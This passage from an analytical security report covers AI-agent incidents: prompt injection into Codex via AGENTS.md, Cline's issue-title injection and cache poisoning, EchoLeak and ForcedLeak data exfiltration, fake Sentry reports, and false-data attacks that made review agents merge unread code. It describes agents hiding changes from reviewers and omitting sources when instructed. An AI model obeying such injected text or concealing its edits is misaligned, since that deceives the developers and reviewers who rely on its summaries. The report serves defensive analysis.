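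A diagram in Google's report shows AI helping the malware find the keys, but the text describes only an attempted search with the assistant. Wiz's account of the code supports the text, since the malware took GitHub tokens directly. The takeover would probably have gone the same way on a laptop with no assistant. Google accordingly focuses its advice on credentials, recommending short-lived tokens limited to particular repositories and deployment roles that cannot create administrators.

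### Whether an attacker who already runs code needs an AI

Code running on a developer's machine can usually read whatever the developer can, with or without an assistant. The Nx attack mostly supports the objection that AI adds little once malicious code is running there. Ordinary code stole the tokens that gave access to the private repositories, and a short script could have searched for the wallet files that one of the prompts listed by name.

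OpenAI took a similar view of a test by NVIDIA's security researchers. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the test. A developer asked Codex, which was working in an isolated environment without internet access, to change the greeting in a small program. The program used a library that the researchers had made malicious. During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Coding agents read this file for a project's standing instructions and normally trust it. The file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and hide the change.

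Codex added the delay and a comment telling any AI summarising the work not to mention the delay. The pull request summary did not mention it.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond what a compromised library and existing access to AI models already allowed, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the library must be running code before the attack can begin.

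OpenAI's argument is sound within the isolated environment, because the library could have edited the program there without the agent. But the pull request leaves that environment and can end up in the company's product. The reviewer receives it as the answer to a colleague's request, with a summary that matches the request. The agent can also fit a change to a program that the library's author has never seen, which would be hard to do with a fixed script.

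The test does not show how often this would work, because NVIDIA gives no success rate and the program was only a few lines long. Anyone who read the changed code would have seen an unexplained delay next to a comment asking AI tools not to mention it. In a pull request with hundreds of changed lines, a reviewer who relied on the summary could easily miss both.

The Nx attacker gained two other things from the assistants. One was a flexible search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, describes the assistant as a search tool that could adapt to each machine. (Okta dates the attack to mid-September and attributes it to phishing, but Nx's timeline contradicts both claims.) The attacker could change the search by rewriting a few sentences, although the low yield suggests that this flexibility helped little in August 2025.

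The other was a trusted process. Coding agents normally read through a developer's files, so security software has less reason to flag this than if an unknown program did it. Google recommends monitoring agents as closely as administrators' command-line tools. Using a trusted process only partly hid the Nx attack, because the rest of the malware behaved conspicuously. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran one of the malicious versions under its own monitoring product, which flagged the package for contacting GitHub during installation.

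NVIDIA recommends guarding against hidden changes by restricting which files an agent can read and write, especially instruction files, and by setting alerts for unexpected edits. It also suggests having other AI agents check pull requests. These agents would also need protection, since a single code comment was enough to mislead the model that wrote the summary.

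## Cline: from the title of a bug report to a release sent to users

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose extension for VS Code and related editors has about 5 million installs. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, version 2.3.0, on npm. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot), on the machines of people who downloaded it. The attack probably began three weeks earlier, with a bug report whose title contained instructions for an AI.

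On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job to their build pipeline that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or request) and asked it to triage the issue, meaning to sort it and write a first reply. The job passed the issue's title to Claude. The Nx attack had also begun with a title that a pipeline job mishandled, but in that case the title reached an ordinary command line instead of a language model.

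### Five boundaries between a stranger and the publishing keys

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, traces a path from a new issue to the keys with which Cline publishes its software. Five boundaries should have blocked that path:

1. Who could start the job. Cline had set it to accept issues from anyone with a GitHub account, so a stranger could start Claude inside the pipeline at will.
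2. What entered the prompt. The job copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, alongside Cline's own instructions.
3. What the agent could do. Claude could run any command on the temporary machine that GitHub supplied for the job, although triage needs little more than reading and commenting.
4. What the job shared with other jobs. It used the same cache, a store of downloaded components that later jobs can reuse, as the job that published Cline's nightly test releases.
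5. What the publishing keys covered. The nightly job held keys for Microsoft's extension marketplace, Open VSX and npm, and all of them could publish production releases too.

In Khan's tests, the title presented installing a package as a step Claude had to complete before triaging the issue. An npm package can run a script during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code first. The package also appeared to come from Cline because GitHub makes commits in an outsider's copy of a repository available under the original repository's address, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains.

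### Why limiting the triage job's secrets was not enough

Cline had restricted the triage job's GitHub token so that it could read the code and write on issues, but could not change the code. The job's only other secret was an Anthropic API key. Someone who reviewed this job alone could reasonably have concluded that an attacker could only steal that key and cause odd replies to bug reports.

The job could use the cache to change what another job would run. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for pipeline jobs, every job on a repository's main branch could at that time read and write the same cache, even if the job's settings didn't mention one. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore force GitHub to delete the genuine components, then store altered ones under the same names. Until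 November 2025 GitHub made these deletions only once a day. It then began making them immediately, so a single run of the triage job was long enough for the swap.

At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would fetch the altered components and run them with access to the publishing keys. This risk doesn't appear in a list of the triage job's permissions, because the theft happens hours later in a different job and involves that job's keys. In the blast-radius formula, r for the triage job appeared to cover only one throwaway machine, but it included every store the nightly job could publish to.

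The technique was already known. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) describes a case that Khan first took for a false alarm, in which a job ran a stranger's code but had only a read-only token and no secrets. An attacker could still use the cache to get from that job to a privileged one. GitHub describes the same route in the documentation for CodeQL, its code-scanning tool.

Cline's production release job did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. But anyone with the nightly publishing keys could upload a production release from their own computer, without starting that job or asking for approval. Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX issue keys that cover all of a publisher's extensions, and one publisher account owned both the nightly and the production extension. An npm key can be limited to one package, but Cline published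 the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

### Five weeks without an answer, then the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the AI jobs within 30 minutes.

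Cline also began replacing its publishing keys, but staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). They checked their work on an npm page that lists an organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not include the exposed one.

Cline had a second chance to catch the mistake. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held npm and Open VSX keys for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing key and found no unauthorised releases. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the still-valid npm token to publish version 2.3.0.

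StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, lists two warning signs besides the added installation script: a user account had published the version by hand, and it had no provenance record, unlike earlier releases. But npm kept offering 2.3.0 for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30.

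Likhith puts the downloads at roughly 4,000, about the usual number for eight hours. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the previous month, or some 4,600 every eight hours. The attacker did not have to lure anyone, since people and build jobs that requested the latest version from npm received 2.3.0. The number of affected machines is uncertain, because automated systems often download a package repeatedly or without installing it. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

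### How much of the route has evidence behind it

Khan demonstrated only the start of the path. In a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key, he showed that an issue title could make Claude Opus 4.5 run a command. It worked every time, though he does not say how many times he tried. In a note in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He worked out the rest of the path, from the cache to the keys, by reading Cline's settings. He had already used the same cache technique in reports to other projects.

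Rizwan confirms the settings, the shared cache and the nightly job's access to the publishing keys, and that the person who published 2.3.0 used a compromised npm token. The post-mortem is less direct about how that person obtained the token. It explains what an attacker "could" do with such a job but includes no logs of anyone doing it.

Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the failures because a tool he had published for demonstrating cache attacks leaves the same trace, and he concluded that someone had tampered with the cache. He called the triage job the most obvious way in, but did not claim to know that it had been used.

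*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes how the attack probably began. In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found an issue that an unknown account had opened in Cline's repository on 28 January. Its title closely followed the ones Khan had used in his tests. The account's name imitated that of GitHub's own automation, and its owner closed the issue within about five minutes and retitled it as a user error. The test issues in Khan's public test copy had been visible since 2 January, and Bargury infers that the attacker found the method there.

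Bargury attributes the whole attack to this account with high confidence. The attempt on 28 January is well documented, and the timing fits because the nightly jobs began to fail three days later. But his evidence does not link the account to the npm release, so a different person may have published 2.3.0. If he is right about the order of events, Khan's article did not enable the theft, because the attacker had tried the method twelve days before the article appeared. Its publication prompted the clean-up that closed most of the access.

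Bargury also thinks the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. The day before the attempt on Cline, the same account had hidden a command in a branch name to target a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The payload in 2.3.0 also fits this explanation, since an attacker who wanted to steal from users could have done much more.

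### Whether the harm was low

Rizwan calls the effect on users low, because the payload was benign, the exposure window was short and the attack affected only the command-line tool. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also rates the severity as low. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, agrees and compares the release to a prank. He found that it installed OpenClaw but did not start the background service that OpenClaw runs through.

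Bargury objects to the label: "This is as high as it gets." Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it is built to run commands and read files across the whole machine, and its background service survives a restart. Plate's finding weakens this argument considerably, since an agent that nobody has started is of little use to an attacker. Plate sees no need for affected users to replace credentials, while Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, advises replacing any that the machine could reach. Snyk's advice is safer if OpenClaw was already running on the machine or someone later started it.

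Sources disagree over whether the release was malicious. Rizwan writes that Cline delivered no malicious code to anyone, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* lists version 2.3.0 in a database of malicious packages. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenClaw is legitimate software but someone used a stolen key to put it on computers whose owners had not asked for it.

Cline's rating fairly describes what happened to users but reflects little of how serious the break-in was. The "small exposure window" in the post-mortem is the eight hours for which 2.3.0 was available, but the keys were exposed for longer. If the thief took them around the time of the failed nightly jobs, the thief could have published to both extension stores for about a week before Cline replaced those keys on 9 February. An altered extension would have reached many of the 5 million installs through automatic updates. Cline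 compared every release from the period with its source code or its pipeline records and found no other unauthorised version, which is good evidence that nobody used the keys in this way. But no safeguard at Cline would have prevented such a release, and the harm stayed low because of what the attacker chose to publish.

### Agents that review code changes

Some projects have agents review pull requests from strangers and merge the good ones, which is a more consequential task than triage. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stranger can mislead such an agent without giving it any instruction. The title of the Cline issue contained an instruction to Claude. In an agent data injection attack, the stranger's text instead contains false information that the model mistakes for a trustworthy record, such as the name of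 a comment's author or the result of an earlier step.

An agent reviewing a pull request normally reads the description first, then fetches the changed code. Both go into the same prompt, separated by markers. The attacker writes a description that imitates those markers, so that it seems to contain a second step in which the agent fetched the code and found a harmless change. The model treats this fake step as its own earlier work and the review as complete, so it merges the real change without reading it. Choi and colleagues made this attack work against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

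All three agents asked the user for approval before merging, but this did not help, because the agent's explanation was based on the false record and made the merge look safe. A developer who opened the pull request on GitHub would have seen the real code. Choi and colleagues reply that checking by hand defeats the purpose of automated review, but it defeats only part of that purpose, since an agent can still look for bugs and write comments while a person who has seen the code decides on the merge.

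Defences against injected instructions do little against false data, because the agent is still carrying out the user's request and there is no foreign instruction to detect. When Choi and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.2, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts and false data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. The table shows how some added defences changed the success rate of false data, and how much they reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks.

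| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on genuine data fields, which an attacker cannot guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting which actions the agent may take | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each piece of data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A filter that scans incoming text for injected instructions flagged none of the 108 attacks.

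These rates come from simulated email, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and the paper gives no success rate for the attack on code review. That attack is also harder to prepare, because the attacker has to know the markers a product uses between steps, and Choi and colleagues had to get the models to reveal them. The models they tested date from late 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. The results are enough to show that an agent can be unsafe with strangers' text even when its model reliably refuses strangers' orders, although the Cline case might suggest otherwise.

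### Restoring the boundaries

Each boundary that failed at Cline has a matching fix, though the fix for the prompt is only partial. The last row of the table covers the mistake made during the clean-up.

| Boundary | What failed at Cline | Change that would have restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the job | Any GitHub user could | Only trusted accounts start it, or a maintainer approves each run |
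| What enters the prompt | The job copied in a stranger's title | No complete fix, because a triage agent has to read the issue |
| What the agent can do | It could run any command | Reading and commenting only, with no command line |
| What jobs share | Triage could write to the nightly job's cache | Read-only cache for triage, and no cache in jobs that hold publishing keys |
| What the keys cover | Nightly keys could publish production releases | A separate package, publisher account and set of keys for nightly releases |
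| Whether old keys still work | The exposed npm token stayed active | A test of the old key itself, to confirm that npm rejects it |

Snyk advises developers never to insert titles or comments directly into a prompt. This makes an attack less convenient, but an agent that then opens the issue with a tool will read the same words. Restricting who can start the job would have been effective but would have made it much less useful, since strangers file many of the reports that an open-source project wants sorted. Removing the agent's access to the command line would have reduced its usefulness far less. An attacker could still have provoked a foolish reply to a bug report, but could not have reached the cache.

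Cline has made several of these changes. It removed the AI triage jobs and says that any replacement will have read-only access and no command line. Its publishing jobs no longer use the cache. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes only through a direct link between its pipeline and npm. Plate notes that Cline had set up this link before the attack but had apparently left the older, token-based method switched on, so a thief could still publish with a stolen token.

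GitHub has since blocked this route from one job to another for other projects as well. In June, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that a job can no longer write to the main branch's cache if outsiders can trigger it and it runs in the main branch's context. The announcement does not list newly opened issues among its examples, but Cline's triage job met both conditions. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes that spring and summer altered defaults instead of adding options. A changed default also protects maintainers who do not know that their jobs share a cache.

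Other protections still have to be switched on. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes a central policy that controls who may start jobs and overrides the settings of any misconfigured job. In May 2026, GitHub introduced staged publishing for npm, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. That would have stopped version 2.3.0 even though the stolen token still worked.

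Version 12 of npm turns off installation scripts by default, which blocks the method Cline 2.3.0 used to install OpenClaw. It would also have blocked the package in Khan's test, but an agent with an unrestricted command line can download and run a program in many other ways. Since 28 July, GitHub has also held pipeline runs it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). A run triggered by a politely worded bug report may be hard to identify as malicious.

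## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce: assistants that obeyed incoming messages

Office assistants read text from strangers too, because anyone can email a company or fill in a form on its website. In 2025 researchers disclosed flaws in two widely used products. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's mail and files. ForcedLeak affected Salesforce Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records. Through either flaw, a stranger's message could make the assistant send them internal data. Security companies demonstrated both flaws in tests, and no public report describes a real theft through either.

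### EchoLeak: how an email could steer a later answer

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, then adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages can include both emails from outside the company and confidential documents.

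Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, built an attack on this design in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the team's email got past four safeguards:

1. The injection filter. Microsoft scans incoming text for prompt injections. Aim Labs worded its instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter let them through.
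2. The link filter. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
3. The browser's allowlist. Copilot's web page could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.
4. The source references. Copilot can show which emails and documents an answer draws on. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

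Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. A browser loads images automatically and sends the full address to the server, so the text arrived in the attacker's logs. The employee would have seen something like a broken image.

Ravia calls this "zero-click" because nobody has to open the email or follow a link, though the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that makes its search retrieve the email. Aim Labs made this more likely by covering many common workplace topics in one long email. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

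The attack could reach anything in Copilot's prompt, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question. This was only part of what the employee could open, but an attacker could have collected something new each time Copilot used the email to answer a question.

### Microsoft's fix and the evidence about victims

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. In text reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that nobody exploited it and that users don't need to do anything.

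Customers largely have to trust the statement about exploitation, because any stolen data would have left through one of Microsoft's own services. The statement is plausible because Aim Labs reported the flaw privately and published the method only after the fix.

Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* repeats Microsoft's assurance, but its headline suggests a different configuration would have protected customers. Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. His account is better evidence because his team found the flaw and tested the product.

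*EchoLeak*, a scholarly case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and has added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Reddy and Gujral worked from public documents and did not reproduce the attack. Their ratings of eight defences against its steps are theoretical, although one passage presents them as test results.

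According to their ratings, strict limits on where the browser can send requests would have stopped the automatic leak, and excluding outside content from answers by default would not have. Yet they also argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This argument is more convincing than the rating, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot influence the answer.

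### ForcedLeak: instructions in a sales enquiry

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets customers put a form on their public website that turns each visitor's enquiry into a sales record, or "lead". *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, used the feature against Agentforce. Noma's researchers wrote instructions in the form's description field, which accepts long text, and Salesforce stored them with the rest of the enquiry. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, it carried out the researchers' instructions as well as the employee's request.

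The agent then searched the customer database and put the results in an image URL, as Copilot had. These could include other leads' email addresses. The agent ran a new search for the attacker, whereas in EchoLeak the attacker got material that Copilot had already retrieved. The r in the blast-radius formula therefore depended on how much of the database the agent could query.

Salesforce also had an allowlist of addresses from which the page could load images, but it still included a domain that had expired and was for sale. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have registered the domain and received the data there.

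According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Salesforce confirmed the fix in a statement to Martin but did not say whether anyone had exploited the flaw. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. Customers can do this without Salesforce's help, but they could miss an injection written to look like an ordinary enquiry.

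Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the expired domain and, on 8 September, began blocking agents from sending output to any address not on a trusted list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes the change as mandatory and says administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. The protection therefore depends partly on what each customer lists. PromptArmor, the security firm that reported the Slack flaw in 2024, advises customers to avoid broad entries that cover sites where anyone can post, and to block images from a listed domain unless the images are needed.

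Salesforce has since set a stricter default for a newer product. Agentforce Coworker hides all web addresses until an administrator trusts them, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. The example in the instructions is Google Docs, where anyone with an account can publish. Trusting Google Docs does not give an attacker an obvious way to extract data, because outsiders cannot read Google's server logs, but the Teams address used in EchoLeak was not an obvious route either.

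According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company also began in August 2025 to require a person's confirmation before agents take certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Confirmation helps against injected instructions that change something, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, where the data left as soon as the answer appeared on the employee's screen.

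### Private data, outside text and a way out

Both flaws required access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a channel through which data could leave. Willison (2025), a software developer, listed these three conditions in a comment on Ravia's report and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". In *ForcedLeak* (2025), he put the Salesforce flaw in the same class.

| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
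|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail, files and chats that Copilot had retrieved | Sales records that the agent could query |
| Outside text | An email to an employee | An enquiry through a public web form |
| Way out | An image address, relayed by a Teams service | An image address on an expired but trusted domain |
| Reported fix | Stripping of certain links and images, with options to restrict outside messages | Recovery of the domain, and output only to trusted addresses |

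This kind of theft requires an assistant that can access private data, read outside text and send data out, so removing any one of the three prevents it. Salesforce blocked the route for sending data out, and the changes reported at Microsoft include similar limits. This approach disrupts users' work the least. An assistant without private data could not answer questions about the business, and one that ignored outside text could not summarise a customer's email, but few employees would need images loaded from unknown servers.

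Blocking every route by which data can leave is still difficult. Microsoft had protections for both links and images, but Aim Labs found a gap in each. A customer can also create a new route without noticing, for example by connecting an assistant that reads outside mail and internal files to a tool that sends messages. The combination can leak data even if neither product is faulty, so reviewing each product separately could miss the risk.

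The three conditions describe theft only. An agent that can delete files needs neither private data nor a way out to do damage.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of attackers' instructions causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. But nobody is known to have stolen anything with it, and Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Unlike those attacks, EchoLeak did not require the victim to click a link.

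### One flaw and one fix for every customer

Microsoft and Salesforce run their assistants centrally, so a flaw in the shared software exposes every customer that uses the affected feature. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot had over 10,000 business customers by mid-2024. An attacker would still have had to email each target, but could have sent almost the same email to all of them.

The fix also reached all Copilot customers at once, and they had nothing to install or clean up, unlike users of the altered Amazon Q or Claude Code extensions. But a central fix cannot recover data that has already leaked, and it does nothing about access tokens stolen from another vendor.

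Customers depended on the vendors to fix the flaws quickly. Microsoft took about four months and Salesforce six weeks. Most customers did not know about the flaws during that time, so they could not decide to switch the feature off. Keeping quiet was reasonable, because an early warning would also have told attackers where to look, but it meant that each vendor alone decided how long its customers would remain exposed.

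Customers may learn little about a flaw even after it is fixed, as a more recent case shows. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory about a flaw in Copilot's Business Chat that Estevam Arantes, a Microsoft employee, had found. An attacker could exploit it without logging in and without any action by the user, and its severity score is 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, knew of no exploitation and did not ask customers to do anything.

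The advisory gives the cause only as "improper neutralization of special elements", a broad category for mistakes in handling characters with a special meaning to software. A customer cannot tell from this whether the attack came through an email, a document or something else. It is also unclear how long the flaw existed and which data it exposed, so a company checking its own records would not know what to search for.

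Microsoft says it publishes such advisories for transparency, and without this one customers might never have heard of the flaw. The advisory is evidence that Microsoft tests its own assistant and fixes what it finds. But customers can't tell from it whether the fix blocks only this attack or would also stop similar ones.

### Fake error reports that misled coding agents

A central fix is harder when the outside text and the agent belong to different companies. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described an attack that began in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, calls the method "agentjacking".

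A website that uses Sentry includes a public key that visitors' browsers use to report crashes. The key only permits sending reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish, but anyone can copy it and send a fake report. Tenet's researchers formatted a fake report so that part of it looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.

Many developers connect their coding agent to Sentry through an MCP server. When a developer asked the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the invented report, took the false advice as genuine and ran the researchers' code with the developer's access. The code could have reached cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents Tenet tested. The agents ran the code even when instructed to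 ignore untrusted data.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys accepted such reports, and says that more than 100 agents acted on its reports in controlled tests. The Hacker News (2026) describes tests against more than 100 organisations with an 85% success rate. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says an assistant ran the test code at more than 100 companies. These accounts differ on whether the 100 refers to tests or successes, and to agents or companies, so it is unclear what the 85% is a share of.

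The 85% is an estimate of p for agents that have already read the false report, so multiplying it by 2,388 would not give the number of organisations an attacker could take over. A company can have a usable key on its website without any developer having connected an agent to Sentry, and an attack works only after someone asks the agent to look at the errors. The 85% is far higher than GitGuardian's 26% for the Nx attack, though the tasks, models and counting methods all differ.

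Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string from the attack. An attacker could probably get past the filter by changing the string. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* criticises the filter for treating the symptom and notes that support tickets and documentation carry the same risk.

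Sentry has a reasonable case, since it must accept reports from strangers' browsers, where the errors happen, and does not control how another company's agent treats them. It could still make its MCP server separate visitors' text more clearly from Sentry's own advice. That would make malicious text harder to disguise as advice, but as with other labels on outside text, an agent might still follow a well-written fake.

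Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own because it ran the search, the assistant and the page that displayed the answer. In Tenet's attack, Sentry stored the false report, another company made the agent, and the customer had connected the two.

The attack got past the firewalls, login controls and device monitoring that Tenet names, because each step looked like something the developer was allowed to do. But the same false report does much less damage if the agent has no cloud keys and cannot contact unknown servers. Tenet, which sells protection for agents while they are running, therefore makes too strong a claim when it concludes that the attack can now be caught only there.

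## Drift, Context.ai and LiteLLM: AI services that hold their customers' keys

Tenet's fake error reports and the poisoned messages to Copilot and Agentforce worked by misleading a model. In three other incidents, from August 2025 to April 2026, attackers instead reached AI suppliers' customers by going after keys. Drift, a chatbot for company websites, held tokens for its customers' sales records. Context.ai, which made AI agents for office work, held tokens for its users' work accounts. LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, runs on machines where its users keep their own keys.

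In the blast-radius formula, p is the share of attempts that succeed. A stolen key puts p close to 1, and training a model to refuse bad instructions will not lower it. The damage depends on how many keys the supplier holds and what each one opens.

### Drift: stolen tokens and ten days of copying

Drift is a chatbot owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection.

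The intrusion began months before anyone used those tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which publishes findings from Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, the first suspicious activity was on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's published summary doesn't explain it either.

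From 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. This required no flaw in Salesforce, which accepted the requests because they carried a valid token. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker counted the records of each kind, exported them in bulk, and then searched the copies for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The attacker deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still find out what had been copied.

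The exported records included support cases, in which people sometimes paste passwords or keys. The theft could therefore also endanger the customers of a company that used Drift. Those customers had no reason to know which chatbot the company had connected to its records.

The security company Sophos was also using Drift at the time of the break-in, but had never connected it to Salesforce, so Drift held no Sophos token for Salesforce that could be stolen. Sophos (2025) says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

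### Why Google counted over 700 organisations

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The number is so high because one break-in gave the attacker tokens for many companies, and stealing from each additional company took very little effort. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Austin Larsen of Google as saying that the attacker used a Python tool to automate the theft for each organisation.

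Google's figure of 700 covers organisations that were potentially affected, and may include some that lost little or no data. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, but that count leaves out any company that was still checking or had chosen to say nothing. The true number is probably somewhere in between. Google did not put the 700 figure in its written report, so it is hard to tell how it decided which organisations to include.

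### From Salesforce to other connected services

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. That day, Salesloft told customers it had detected "a security issue" and asked them to reconnect. As Krebs on Security (2025) points out, the notice gave no sign that anyone had already stolen the tokens. A customer who did only what it asked would have restored the connection without looking for passwords in the exposed records. Google issued its warning six days later.

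Salesloft also said at first that the incident did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Google corrected this on 28 August. The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts specifically linked to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read other mail at the same companies. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

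Salesforce cut Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and the marketing product Pardot, and later paused Salesloft's other integrations as a precaution. Salesloft took the Drift chatbot offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Salesloft could cancel every customer's OAuth tokens by replacing its own central keys. But if a customer had connected a service with an API key, only the customer could revoke that key, inside the other service. A company that had forgotten about such a connection would have left it open.

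### Context.ai: one employee's "Allow All"

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a workspace in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, which required tokens. At least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for other businesses, signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All".

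Vercel's own bulletin, Vercel (2026), and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) together give the path:

1. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment and probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
2. The attacker used access gained from Context.ai to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
3. That account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to internal Vercel systems.
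4. Inside those systems, the attacker listed and decrypted settings that belonged to Vercel's customers.

The third step is the least clear. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests that the attacker may have used single sign-on, a password found in the employee's mail or files, or another connected tool, but Vercel has not said which.

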